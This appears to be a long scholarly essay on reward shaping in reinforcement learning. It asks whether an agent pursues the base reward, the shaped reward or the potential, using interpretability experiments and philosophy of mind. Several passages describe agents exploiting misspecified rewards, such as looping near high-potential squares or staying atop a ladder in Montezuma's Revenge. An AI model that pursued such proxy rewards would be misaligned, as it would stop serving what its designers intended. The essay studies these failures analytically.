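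The researchers had more success with the agent's weights. They trained copies of the agent further on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted some of the resulting weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original perform as well as the retrained copies. They interpret this as evidence of reflexes tied to particular goals, and found no general mechanism that they could direct at any goal.

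A researcher could try a similar transplant on a shaped critic. Retraining the critic on the base reward alone should change its output from V − Φ to V. The changed weights would show where the network can add Φ back, but not where Φ had been stored or whether it had been stored separately, because retraining could build a new estimate of Φ and leave the original computation in place.

### When a readable quantity has little effect

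A probe may read a quantity perfectly from a model whose actions don't reflect it. Luo and colleagues found that in 34% to 58% of grid states, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. They also tested a simulated online shop, where they estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times. There, the probe was right and the model wrong in 40% to 44% of cases.

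Luo and colleagues then tried to make the models use this information. Pushing the activations along the probe's directions had small and inconsistent effects. A second method worked better. They took pairs of observations that differed only in whether one square was blocked, and recorded the change in the four move values, Δv, and the change in the activations, Δh. They then fitted a matrix B so that

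Δh ≈ B Δv.

To raise the value of a move, the researchers added B times the desired change in value to the network's activations, where B describes how the activations normally change when the values change. This differs from a probe, which finds the directions that best predict the values. Applying the edit repeatedly during the task raised success on the grid from 14% to 30% for the weakest model, and from 58% to 64% and 59% to 68% for the other two. Random edits of the same size did not consistently shift the models' preferences in this way.

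The same method could help in a search for Φ. In the experiment proposed earlier, each of ten symbols selects a different potential. Two inputs that differ only in the symbol have different potentials but nearly the same base value V, so comparing them would show how the activations change with Φ. The shaped value V' = V − Φ also changes between these inputs, so the comparison could pick out V' by mistake. A second set of pairs, differing only in the position of the gap in the wall, would help catch this error. Moving the gap changes V and V' but not Φ, so the activations along a direction that represents Φ should stay the same.

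The test of success would have to be different, however. Luo and colleagues checked whether their edits changed the model's choice of move. They edited the values of different next squares, so raising one value should make the move to that square more attractive. A perfect edit to the current state's potential would not change the choice, so the researcher would have to check the critic's output or the overall level of a Q-network's values instead.

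Failed edits are also hard to interpret in large models. In the first of their two studies, Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted π0.5's first-layer reading by 20% of the task. Probes in later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the demonstration. The study tested only one direction, one layer and one edit size.

Arghal and colleagues replaced whole sets of activations instead. They made pairs of grids in which the agent or the goal had moved far enough to change the best action, and copied activations from one to the other. Copying a single layer's activations changed none of 456 actions, while copying those of all layers at once always changed the action. The single-layer edits may have failed because every layer of a transformer can attend to the description of the grid, so the original information can return after an edit.

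In a small critic with a few layers and no connections that skip layers, everything that affects the output must pass through each layer, so editing one layer is a fairer test. If replacing all of one layer's activations did not change the critic's output, the likely explanation would be an error in the code.

### Silencing "value neurons"

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to predict, from a language model's activations, whether the model would solve a mathematics problem. As with a critic, the training also pushed predictions at successive points in an answer to agree. They ranked the individual numbers in each layer's activations, which they call neurons, by the size of the weights the predictor gave them. Fewer than 1% of the neurons predicted success about as well as the whole layer.

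To test whether the model's accuracy depended on these "value neurons", the researchers set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, normally solved 75.2% of 500 mathematics problems. The table shows its accuracy after they zeroed different, equal-sized groups of neurons. One comparison group came from a probe that predicted the next token instead of success. Another came from Wanda, a standard method for deciding which parts of a network are safe to remove.

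| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Wanda's top neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

Silencing the value neurons in layer 2 reduced accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 93.0% to 52.8%. Accuracy changed much less on two tests of factual recall, going from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. Silencing these neurons therefore did not disable the model entirely, though a long calculation may be easier to disrupt than the recall of a single fact.

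Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. A predictor trained on different answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons may also overlap with the few that have unusually large activations, and zeroing those could disrupt the model whatever they represent. Random selection would usually miss such neurons. This explanation is plausible because Wanda considers activation size, and zeroing the neurons it selected in layer 3 lowered performance by 27 points.

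Silencing these neurons also can't show that the model uses them as an estimate of value. If the model does use them that way, raising their activity slightly should make it act as though success were more likely, by a predictable amount. The equivalent for a shaped critic is the test described earlier, in which the researcher raises Φ and checks the output. If performance collapsed when the researcher set the neurons for Φ to zero, that would show only that the network needs those neurons, not that they store a potential.

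Xu and colleagues found a second group of neurons that track sudden changes in the model's chance of success between one paragraph of an answer and the next. These neurons correspond to a critic's one-step errors, which shaping leaves unchanged when the critic is accurate. This suggests a more specific test. If a shaped network contained both kinds of neurons, its value neurons should differ from those of its unshaped twin by an amount that depends on Φ, while its error neurons should respond as the twin's do. A difference in the error neurons would suggest an inaccurate critic or a mistake in the shaping.

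### Two prediction errors in the brain

Xu and colleagues named the second group "dopamine neurons", after brain cells whose activity resembles a prediction error for reward. In 2013, Diuk and colleagues tested whether the human brain can track two such errors at once. They scanned people's brains during a two-level task in which a surprise about one part could coincide with a surprise about the whole, and they designed it so that the two errors were uncorrelated. Signals in the ventral striatum and the ventral tegmental area, two regions involved in learning from reward, reflected both errors separately.

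A reward for reaching a subgoal differs from a potential in two ways. It can train a separate skill with its own expected value and prediction error, so the learner must keep two signals apart, whereas a shaped agent has only one. It can also change which behavior is best. If a person earns a bonus every time they unlock a door, they may earn more by repeatedly locking and unlocking it. With a potential, they would lose the bonus each time they locked it. The closest artificial counterpart to the brain result is a critic with a separate head for each part of the reward, like SAC-D.

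## When would it matter which quantity the agent pursues?

The choice would matter whenever the potential Φ stops cancelling. The base reward R and the shaped reward R' lead to the same actions only if the agent combines each reward with the values computed for that reward, and keeps the discount factor and horizon (the number of steps over which it counts reward) that the shaping term assumes. If a designer changes one of these without changing the others, some multiple of Φ stays in the calculation, and an agent that plans with R may act differently from one that plans with R'.

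### One reward with the other's values

A planner that looks one step ahead scores each action by its reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Suppose an engineer builds such a planner for the four-square corridor, using a shaped agent's critic but the base reward. On square B, stepping back scores 0 + 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656 and stepping forward scores 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the planner retreats to A. With the shaped reward, stepping back scores 0.456 and stepping forward scores 0.61, so it advances.

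The mixed score is R + γV'(s'), which equals R + γV(s') − γΦ(s'). The planner therefore penalizes every move by the discounted potential of the square it leads to, so it avoids the squares the designer marked as promising. The opposite mixture, shaped reward with base values, adds a bonus of γΦ(s'). The table shows the scores for stepping forward and back.

| Square | R' with V' (forward, back) | R with V' (forward, back) | R' with V (forward, back) |
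|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.61, 0.456 | 0.45, 0.656 | 0.97, 0.456 |
| C | 0.5, 0.329 | 0.36, 0.549 | 1.04, 0.509 |
| D | 0.4, 0.21 | 1, 0.45 | 0.4, 0.57 |

A planner that starts on A moves between A and B forever if it uses the base reward with shaped values. If it uses the shaped reward with base values, it walks up to D and moves between D and C forever. Looking further ahead helps, because the error after n steps is only γⁿΦ(s_n) and the planner may see the real reward before then. With the base reward and shaped values, a planner on B that looks three steps ahead finds the goal, which scores 0.81 against 0.53 for its best alternative.

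Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) avoided this mistake when they reused a trained critic in *Don't throw away your value model!* They combined PPO-trained language models with a tree search, which tries many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. PPO had penalized the models at each token for departing from their original behaviour, so the critic's values included future penalties. The search applied the same penalties and discount factor. It succeeded in steering text towards a positive tone 34 percentage points more often than sampling from the model alone, and towards a negative tone 26 points more often.

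They did have to change how the search scores untried actions. Standard tree search starts these at zero, but their critic's values could be in the tens, so zero was not neutral and the search hardly explored. They used the value of the current state as the starting score instead. A potential could cause the same problem, because it shifts the scores of tried actions but not a fixed starting score of zero.

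### A different discount factor

Suppose the agent plans with a discount factor g, but its reward still contains the shaping term built for γ. This leaves the extra reward mentioned earlier, because the term equals

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [gΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − g)Φ(s').

The bracketed term is a valid shaping term for g, so it doesn't change the optimal policy. The rest is a real reward for entering high-potential states if g is below γ, and a penalty if g is above it.

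In the corridor, with g = 0.5, the leftover gives a reward of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for entering C and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for entering D. An agent on D could step back to C, return to D and repeat this forever. Without the valid shaping term, this loop is worth (0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.37, while entering the goal is worth 1, so the agent still finishes.

A potential three times as large as the designer's (0, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8) would not change the best policy under the original discount factor of 0.9. With g = 0.5, however, going back and forth would be worth 1.12, so the agent would never enter the goal. The same would happen for any g below about 0.67. If g were closer to 0.9, the potential would have to be larger to have this effect. With g = 0.89, it would have to be about 22 times the designer's.

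Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that any change in the discount factor, however small, can alter an agent's choice under some potential. In their example, an agent can go from a first state to a last one directly or through a middle state with potential x. If the other potentials are zero, shaping adds γx to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracts x from the reward for leaving it. An agent with discount factor g therefore gains γx − gx = (γ − g)x from the detour. If g differs from γ at all, a large enough positive or negative x can reverse the agent's choice.

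A method that infers rewards from behaviour can fit an agent's behaviour perfectly and still infer a reward very different from the true one if it assumes a slightly wrong discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this result to predicting behaviour under a new discount factor. Two rewards that fit an agent equally well under the original discount factor can rank policies in nearly opposite orders under the new one.

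The leftover can also be useful. If Φ equals the optimal value function, the shaped reward in the corridor only penalizes wrong moves, so an agent can find the best route with any discount factor, even zero. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) use this idea to speed up training. They lower the discount factor to g and deliberately add (γ − g)Φ(s') to the base reward, so the potential replaces the distant rewards that the agent now mostly ignores. They prove that this introduces no bias if the potential is the optimal value function, and they raise g back towards γ during training in case it isn't.

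An example with a chain of ten states and half the original discount factor illustrates the risk. The agent found the best policy when the potential came from the values of a random policy, but not when it came from the values of a short-sighted one. The random policy earned less from the starting state than the short-sighted policy, but its values followed the same trend along the chain as the optimal values.

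### A shorter horizon

If an agent counts reward for only T steps, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) acts as a reward for the state the agent ends in. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) describes this effect as a bias that comes with the time limits of practical algorithms.

Suppose the agent is on D with two steps left. It can enter the goal, or step back to C and return to D. Leaving out −Φ(D), which both plans share, entering the goal is worth 1 and returning to D is worth 0.81Φ(D). With the designer's potential, returning to D is worth 0.486, so an agent that plans with the shaped reward enters the goal. With the tripled potential, returning is worth 1.458, so the same agent ends its episode on D. An agent that plans with the base reward would enter the goal in both cases.

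Setting the final potential to zero, as Grześ recommends, removes this incentive, but it may also leave a planner with a short horizon no way to rank its plans. From A, no three-step plan reaches the goal, so every plan has a base reward of zero. With the designer's potential left in place, the plan that ends on D scores 0.729 × 0.6 = 0.437, more than any other. Grześ notes that planning uses of shaping require a nonzero final potential for this reason.

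### An outside offer

Shaping can affect how an agent compares the task with something outside it, although it doesn't affect choices between actions within the task. Suppose someone offers the agent a payment of 0.6 to leave the corridor from square D. A system that compares the payment with the critic's output of 0.4 would accept. An agent that pursued the base reward would refuse, because the base value of D is 1. The two would choose differently for any payment between 0.4 and 1.

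The conflict comes from mistakenly subtracting the potential from only one side of the comparison. It disappears if leaving is also a shaped action. Leaving takes the agent from a state with potential 0.6 to an ending with potential zero, which adds a shaping term of −0.6. The payment is then worth 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, less than the critic's 0.4, so the system refuses. Accepting would lose it 0.4, the same as under the base reward.

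Hierarchical agents face this problem whenever a higher level chooses between subtasks. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes agents that receive extra "pseudo-rewards" for finishing a subtask in a good state. These would "contaminate" the values that the higher levels use, so the method learns two sets of values for each subtask. The set that includes the pseudo-rewards guides choices within the subtask, and the parent task uses the set without them to decide which subtask to run. A shaped agent with only one critic has no equivalent set of values that leaves out the shaping rewards.

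### Rewarding the potential itself

An agent might also pursue high-potential states for their own sake. Ordinary shaping doesn't reward this, because it subtracts each state's potential on the next move, as Müller and Kudenko note. If the agent instead received an extra reward of Φ(s') for every move, with nothing subtracted afterwards, an agent on D could go back and forth between C and D for a total of (0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.81) = 4.95. Entering the goal would still be worth 1. Even a quarter of this extra reward would keep the agent out of the goal.

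*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a three-state example to show how badly this kind of mistake can turn out.

- The common state has a reward of 0. If the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε on each step.
- The instrumental goal comes next and has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal goal has a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

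The aim is to maximize average reward per step. The best policy keeps moving, and the worst stays at the instrumental goal for an average of −1.

With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, an agent that keeps moving spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two states. Its average reward is (20 − 1) / 17 = 1.12. Suppose a mistaken reward function gives the instrumental goal 1.5 instead of −1. Staying there appears to earn 1.5 per step, and moving on appears to earn only (1.5 + 20) / 17 = 1.26, so the agent stays and its true average reward falls to −1.

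Marklund and colleagues study mistakes that come from mixing value into reward. In the simplest case, the mistaken reward is (1 − β)r + βV, where r is the true reward, V is the optimal value function measured relative to the average reward, and β is the degree of conflation. With the numbers above, a β of about 0.13 is enough to produce the worst policy. They prove that for any positive β, the best policy under the mistaken reward is the worst under the true one if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In an extended version (2025), they show that ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² are sufficient. For a β of 0.1, that means ε below 1/30 and M above 900.

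Using the same value function as a potential would do no harm. With the numbers above, moving from the common state to the instrumental goal would add 16.76, moving on to the terminal goal would add 2.12, and returning to the common state would subtract 18.88. The total around the loop is zero, and staying at the instrumental goal also adds zero. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives this cancellation as the original motivation for shaping with a potential.

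Value can get into a reward function without anyone intending it. People often choose an option for what it will lead to, as when someone who dislikes vegetables eats them for their health. A common method for learning rewards from human choices assumes that people compare behaviours only by the rewards within them. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also count the value of the final state, and compare single steps from the same starting state, this method learns the value function instead of the reward, up to a constant. In the three-state example, this error is enough to produce the worst policy when M is above about 1.08.

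Marklund and colleagues point to a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of finishing the level. They expect trouble when an agent can rarely visit high-reward states but can often visit states that have high value and little reward of their own. The corridor fits this description because the agent can enter the goal only once but can return to D any number of times. The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and they expect real learned rewards to be messier than an exact mixture of reward and value.

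### Which cases test the agent's ends

The retreat from B is not evidence of what the trained agent pursued, because an engineer combined a reward and a critic from different problems, and the agent never made that combination during training. The accepted payment is usually the same kind of error. It could be evidence of what the agent pursues if the payment really came without a shaping term, and the agent knew this and made the choice itself. An agent that wanted the largest total of the numbers it receives would then take the 0.6, while one that wanted the base reward would refuse.

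Changing the discount factor or horizon can provide a better test, because R and R' then become different objectives, and an agent could pursue either consistently. With the tripled potential, an agent on D with two steps left enters the goal if it plans with R and steps back if it plans with R'. The test works only if the agent computes its actions anew from a reward. An actor that learned which action to take in each state would repeat what it had learned, even if told about the new horizon.

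Values learned under an old discount factor can also mislead an observer. Suppose an agent plans with the shaped reward, the tripled potential and g = 0.5, but still uses a critic learned with γ = 0.9. On D, stepping forward scores −0.8 and stepping back scores −0.72 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.87, so the agent enters the goal. An observer might conclude that it was pursuing the base reward. If the agent recalculated its values for the new discount factor, it would go back and forth between C and D.

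An agent that pursued the potential itself would be easier to spot, since it would stay near D even with the original discount factor and no time limit. Training on the shaped reward discourages staying there, because going back and forth from D earns a total of −0.6 and finishing earns 0.4. An agent that reliably finishes the corridor is therefore unlikely to value each visit to a high-potential square for its own sake, but it could still be pursuing R or R'.

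## Can internal structure decide between two goals that produce the same behaviour?

An agent's internal structure can show how it computes its values. Inferring a goal from that structure is a further step, and philosophers disagree about whether it is legitimate. The closest precedent is a dispute about grammar. Two sets of grammatical rules can allow exactly the same sentences, much as two rewards can favour exactly the same actions. Philosophers have argued since 1970 about what could make it true that a speaker follows one set of rules and not the other.

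### Quine's schoolboys

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined two Danish schools that teach English from different grammars, one modelled on Latin and the other more streamlined. The grammars allow the same sentences, so pupils from both schools end up speaking alike. Both grammars fit every pupil's speech, but each guides only the pupils who learned it. For Quine, a rule guides someone's behaviour only if they know it and can state it. Native speakers usually can't state the rules of English, so their speech only fits those rules, as a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies.

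The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers follow one particular grammar without being able to state it. Quine asked what evidence could show this. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. Speakers' judgements about which sentences are correct can't show which grammar they follow, because both grammars allow the same sentences. Asking speakers which division is right doesn't help either, since the linguist has no test yet for what a right answer would be. Quine allowed that speakers might also be disposed to accept some transformations of a sentence, or some inferences from it, and not others, and that those dispositions could favour one grammar.

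The same problem arises with an agent trained on a shaped reward. Its actions fit the base reward and the shaped reward equally well, and its critic's outputs are consistent with every way of splitting them into a base value and a shaping potential.

### What a speaker loses together and revises together

Gareth Evans answered Quine's challenge in 1981 with a miniature language of ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. Wright (1986) describes and criticizes his answer in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* One theory of the language lists what each of the 100 sentences means. Another gives a meaning to each of the 20 words and adds a rule for combining them. Both assign the same meanings to the same sentences.

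On Evans's account, a speaker tacitly knows the word-by-word theory if the speaker has 20 internal states, one for each word. Two of these states explain the speaker's response to each sentence, and each state helps to explain the responses to ten sentences. A speaker who had only the list would need 100 separate states. Learning and forgetting provide evidence of which kind of speaker someone is. A word-by-word speaker who has met a name and a predicate in other sentences should understand a sentence that combines them the first time they meet it. If illness or injury destroys that speaker's grasp of a name, they should lose the ability to understand all ten sentences that contain it at the same time.

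Martin Davies showed in 1987 that the pattern in which a speaker loses meanings can be misleading evidence of internal structure. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosopher's blog post, retells his counterexample. A speaker has only a list of sentence meanings, but stores its 100 entries in a ten-by-ten block of memory cells that depend on two types of nutrient. When the supply fails, the speaker loses meanings in the same groups as someone who has forgotten a word, even though the supply has nothing to do with what the cells contain.

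Davies therefore added a test of revision. If a speaker learns that a name belongs to a different person, the meanings of all ten sentences with that name should change together. Revision can also distinguish the word-by-word theory from a variant that builds the combining rule into each predicate instead of having a separate one. A change in how names and predicates combine would take one revision under the word-by-word theory and ten under the variant.

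### Applying the test to a shaped critic

The main arm of the experiment proposed earlier has the same form as Evans's language. Its ten goals and ten potentials, each marked by a symbol, combine into 100 pairs. A critic that computes V and Φ separately and subtracts Φ from V is like the word-by-word speaker. A critic that has learned V' for each pair is like the speaker with the list.

Suppose that, in one cell of the grid, V is 0.8 for one goal and 0.5 for another. If the current symbol gives that cell a potential Φ of 0.2, an accurate critic outputs 0.6 and 0.3. If the critic keeps V and Φ apart, damaging the part that carries Φ should raise the outputs for these two goals and the other eight by 0.2. If it has learned each pair of goal and symbol separately, there is no reason to expect damage to shift all ten outputs by the same amount.

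But the nutrient problem also arises for this critic. Suppose the damage cuts off the input that identifies the symbol, and the critic then averages its ten stored values for each goal. The ten potentials average zero in every cell, so the result is V. The outputs become 0.8 and 0.5, as they would if the researcher had erased a separate Φ.

For the revision test, the researcher changes one symbol's potential from 0.2 to 0.5 and retrains the critic on the first goal only. The retraining should include the nine unchanged symbols, or the critic could fit the new data by lowering V for that goal. The first goal's output falls to 0.3. If V and Φ are separate, the second goal's output should fall from 0.3 to 0, even though the critic was not retrained on that goal. If the critic has a list instead, nothing in the retraining would make the second output change in step with the first.

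A critic with a list could also produce this result by learning a correction of −0.3 that applies whenever the symbol appears. The correction would carry over to every goal, even though the critic had never stored the old potential separately. The researcher can test for this by finding the part that retraining changed and erasing its contribution. The table compares three critics, including one that splits the value differently from the designer, with V − Φ/2 in one part and Φ/2 in another. The comparison is for the case where retraining changes only the second part.

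| Outputs for the two goals | V and Φ separate | V − Φ/2 and Φ/2 separate | List of V' values, plus a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.3 |
| After retraining | 0.3, 0 | 0.3, 0 | 0.3, 0 |
| After erasing the part that changed | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.3 |

Only the last row can distinguish the critics. A result of 0.8 and 0.5 would be good evidence for the designer's split. A result of 0.6 and 0.3 would be less decisive, because a critic with a separate Φ might also produce it by learning the change as a correction and leaving its old Φ unchanged.

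A further test is to add an eleventh goal, train the critic on it with only one of the ten symbols, and see whether the learning transfers to the others. A critic that already has ten separate potentials needs to learn only a new V, so it should soon give correct values for the new goal with the other nine symbols. A critic with a list would have to learn the nine remaining goal-symbol pairs from scratch.

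Davies doubted that his criterion could apply to neural networks. In a network, the word "coffee" produces somewhat different activations in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he argued that nothing common to both could trigger the same internal process. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, replies that language models give related inputs similar activations, and that similarity is enough. She relies on experiments in which researchers edited a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower. The edit also changed the model's answers to differently worded questions, as one would expect if the answers shared a single internal cause instead of being memorized separately. Budding considers this evidence preliminary, and it concerns facts, not goals, but a search for Φ could use the same kind of edit.

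### From structure to a goal

Suppose every test favours separate representations of V and Φ. A structuralist, who thinks internal structure fixes what an agent pursues, could argue that the critic's values have two causal sources, one of which tracks task reward and would stay the same if the designer replaced the potential. On this view, the agent values the task itself, and the potential is an addition. If the tests showed only V', the structuralist would conclude that the agent pursues the shaped reward as a whole.

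Daniel Dennett argues that an agent can have a goal without having a matching part inside it. In *True Believers* (1981), he says we can predict what something will do from its physics, from what it is designed to do, or from the beliefs and desires that a rational agent in its position ought to have. He calls the third method the intentional stance. On his view, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail this way really has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them. He excludes trivial cases such as a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is, because assuming this desire doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already know.

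In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses pictures of black bars to explain why the process behind a pattern may not matter. One program prints clean bars and then adds random specks. Another starts with blurred clusters of dots and sharpens them until bars appear. He argues that it can be rational to ignore this difference and describe both pictures as bars, even with good evidence about which program made each one. For critics, this means that a separate Φ may be a real feature of the machinery without making any difference to the agent's goal.

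Dennett also accepts that two different accounts of a person's goals can predict her behaviour equally well. In his example, Brown and Jones predict what Ella will do from different accounts of her beliefs and desires. Each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and in the long run they do equally well. Dennett holds that there need be no deeper fact that makes either account the true one.

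Donald Davidson compared such rival accounts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett rejects the comparison because Brown and Jones make different predictions. But it fits R and R' better. Under the conditions of the shaping theorem, they favour the same actions everywhere, and anyone who knows Φ can convert one set of values into the other. R is simpler, with one nonzero reward in the corridor where R' has seven, but an interpreter who preferred it for that reason would be choosing a convenient description, as one might choose Celsius.

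The structuralist can answer that Dennett considers too narrow a range of predictions. Two critics with identical outputs can respond differently to damage, retraining and new goals, and a description of their structure predicts how. These responses are the further dispositions Quine asked for. Dennett could reply that these dispositions belong to the design stance. On this view, they are facts about how a thing is built, like whether a clock runs on a spring or a battery, and they don't help decide between the two goals.

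Dennett's thermostat example suggests a better answer. A simple thermostat could also control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it makes its states concern temperature. If engineers give it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel, fewer other jobs would suit its internal organization. Dennett concludes that rich enough behaviour severely constrains internal structure. The same holds for goals. An agent that correctly refuses the unshaped reward offered for leaving square D needs the base value of finishing, which the critic's output alone doesn't supply. A separate V would then help explain the agent's choices as well as its arithmetic.

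Dennett could accept all of this, because R and R' no longer predict the same behaviour once such offers are possible. The remaining dispute is about agents for which R and R' always predict the same behaviour. For these agents, the structuralist has shown how the critic works but still has to give a reason to call this a fact about goals.

### Does the structure show what the agent wants?

Evans would have seen the gap, because he denied that tacit knowledge of a grammar is a belief. Wright explains why with a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. Saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that it avoids the food. A person with that belief could keep the food from their family, feed it to an enemy, or take small doses to build up resistance. The belief can serve any number of projects, depending on what else the person believes and wants. Tacit knowledge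 of a word's meaning only helps the speaker understand and produce sentences. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that such tacit knowledge isn't knowledge of any kind.

By this standard, V and Φ in an ordinary critic are closer to the rat than to the person. The critic uses them only to produce V', and only V' trains the actor. The same structure could therefore support the opposite conclusion, that the agent pursues R' and happens to compute it in two steps. After training, the actor can run without the critic, so even a critic that separates V and Φ perfectly may have no effect on the agent's later behaviour.

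The structuralist can respond by strengthening the criterion, so that a separate V counts as evidence of a goal only if the agent uses it for several purposes, such as planning a route, deciding whether to accept an outside offer and choosing between tasks. Wright's discussion of intention suggests another requirement. He writes that an intention differs from a mere disposition because people can pursue it by mistaken means and can change course when one way fails. An agent that looked for another route when a wall blocked the first would meet this requirement equally well with R or R' as its goal. The outside offer is a more useful test because the agent's response would depend on which of the two was its goal. Whether passing that test would amount to wanting depends on which theory of desire is correct.

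Wright also asks why we should describe the internal parts in terms of meaning. Evans's evidence would fit the plain list equally well if we added that a single physical state contributes to every sentence containing a certain name. Similarly, a researcher could say that a critic outputs V' and that one group of its units affects ten pairs, without calling that group a potential. Alexander Miller replied that a theory which has to deliver the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever terms it uses. His reply is stronger for a critic, because Φ is a number with a precisely defined role. If the units pass the intervention tests described earlier, it is reasonable to say that they represent the potential, although this does not answer the objection about wanting.

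### Is structure as ambiguous as behaviour?

More than one causal description may fit the same network, as the experiments on tiny XOR networks showed. Johnson and Lepore (2004) describe a similar problem for language. They distinguish a grammar, the way a speaker's mind represents it, and the physical state that realizes this representation. Knowing one of these doesn't favour any particular theory of the next. If evidence at one level never settled the next, examining the agent's internals would only move the ambiguity to another level.

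For a critic with many goals and potentials, we can calculate how much ambiguity is left. Suppose the tests show that one part depends on the goal and the layout of the wall but not on the symbol, while the other depends on the symbol but not on the goal or the layout. Both can depend on the agent's cell s. Call the first part f(G, s), where G stands for the goal and layout, and the second g(P, s), where P stands for the symbol. An accurate critic that subtracts the second from the first must satisfy

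f(G, s) − g(P, s) = V(G, s) − Φ(P, s)

for every combination. Rearranging gives

f(G, s) − V(G, s) = g(P, s) − Φ(P, s).

The left side doesn't depend on P and the right side doesn't depend on G, so both must equal some function c(s) of the cell alone. The two parts are therefore V + c and Φ + c.

Behaviour and outputs alone allowed a free choice of one number for each of the 14,400 inputs. The causal evidence reduces this to one for each cell the agent can occupy, at most 74, so some ambiguity remains. For example, it rules out the split into V − Φ/2 and Φ/2, because V − Φ/2 depends on the symbol.

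Most shaped agents, however, train with a single potential. If Φ never varies between episodes, it depends only on the cell, so c can absorb all of it. Setting c to −Φ puts V − Φ in the first part and zero in the second. Similarly, in a language with ten names and only one predicate, no pattern across sentences can separate the predicate's meaning from what the names contribute. A researcher could still look for separate parts by moving a wall or replacing the potential after training, though replacing the potential might create a separation that wasn't there before. Dennett allows that it can be an objective fact that two accounts of an agent are equally good, and an agent trained with one fixed potential may be such a case.

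## Would the base reward or the potential be the agent's terminal end?

Even if a trained critic contained separate estimates of the base value V and the potential Φ, the potential would not be the agent's terminal end under any of the main theories of desire. The theories differ on whether the end is the base reward or the shaped reward, and on whether the agent has an end at all. What each theory implies depends on how the agent uses the two quantities, or on its training history, and hardly at all on whether the critic estimates them separately.

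A shaped agent receives the base reward R and the shaping term F only as a sum. Even if it wants reward for its own sake and everything else as a means to it, which reward it wants remains open. *Reinforcement learning*, Haas's guide for philosophers, describes a state's reward as its intrinsic desirability, which doesn't settle the question. Four cases show where the theories differ.

- **Actor alone.** Training is over, the designer has discarded the critic, and the actor's weights no longer change.
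- **Fused critic.** Training continues, and the critic computes the shaped value V' directly.
- **Two-part critic.** Training continues, and the critic computes V and Φ but uses them only to output V − Φ.
- **Planner.** Training is over. The agent has a model of its environment and separate estimates of the base reward and the potential, and it chooses actions by computing values from the base reward alone.

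### Ends that outlast their means

According to the fuller version of the action-based theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wanting something means being disposed to take whatever actions you believe will bring it about. This suggests a test for terminal ends, since people keep pursuing an end but drop a means when it stops leading to anything else. *Theorizing about desire* (2008), a blog post, gives the example of someone who feels tempted to eat a plastic apple, thinking it is real. A desire for a nice taste, together with the mistaken belief, explains both the temptation and why the person loses interest on discovering the plastic.

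Finlay (2023), in *Motivation to the Means*, argues that wanting an end already includes being motivated towards the means, without help from a further faculty of reason. If he is right, we don't need to posit a second desire, for progress, to explain why an agent that wants to reach the goal walks towards it.

The test can be run in the four-square corridor by sealing the door after square D, so that no move earns base reward. An agent that wanted high-potential squares for their own sake would still go to D and stay nearby, while one that wanted the base reward would have no reason to go anywhere.

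An agent that wanted the shaped reward would have no reason to go anywhere either. The task now never ends, so the shaping terms add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. An agent that starts at D gets a total of −0.6 whether it stays there or walks back to A. The potential therefore fails the test even in an agent that pursues the whole shaped reward, because shaping never makes a square worth reaching for its own sake.

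But persistence isn't enough to make something an end. The actor alone would keep walking to D and pushing at the sealed door, because it learned to step forward. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, describes a man with a habit of leaving the refrigerator open. He usually overcomes it, but sometimes doesn't when he is very hungry, and hours later he may be annoyed that the milk has gone bad. He is disposed to leave the door open but doesn't desire to. Psychologists similarly distinguish habits from goal-directed actions, and *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a blog post, asks whether goal-directed behaviour is what agents do when they plan with a model.

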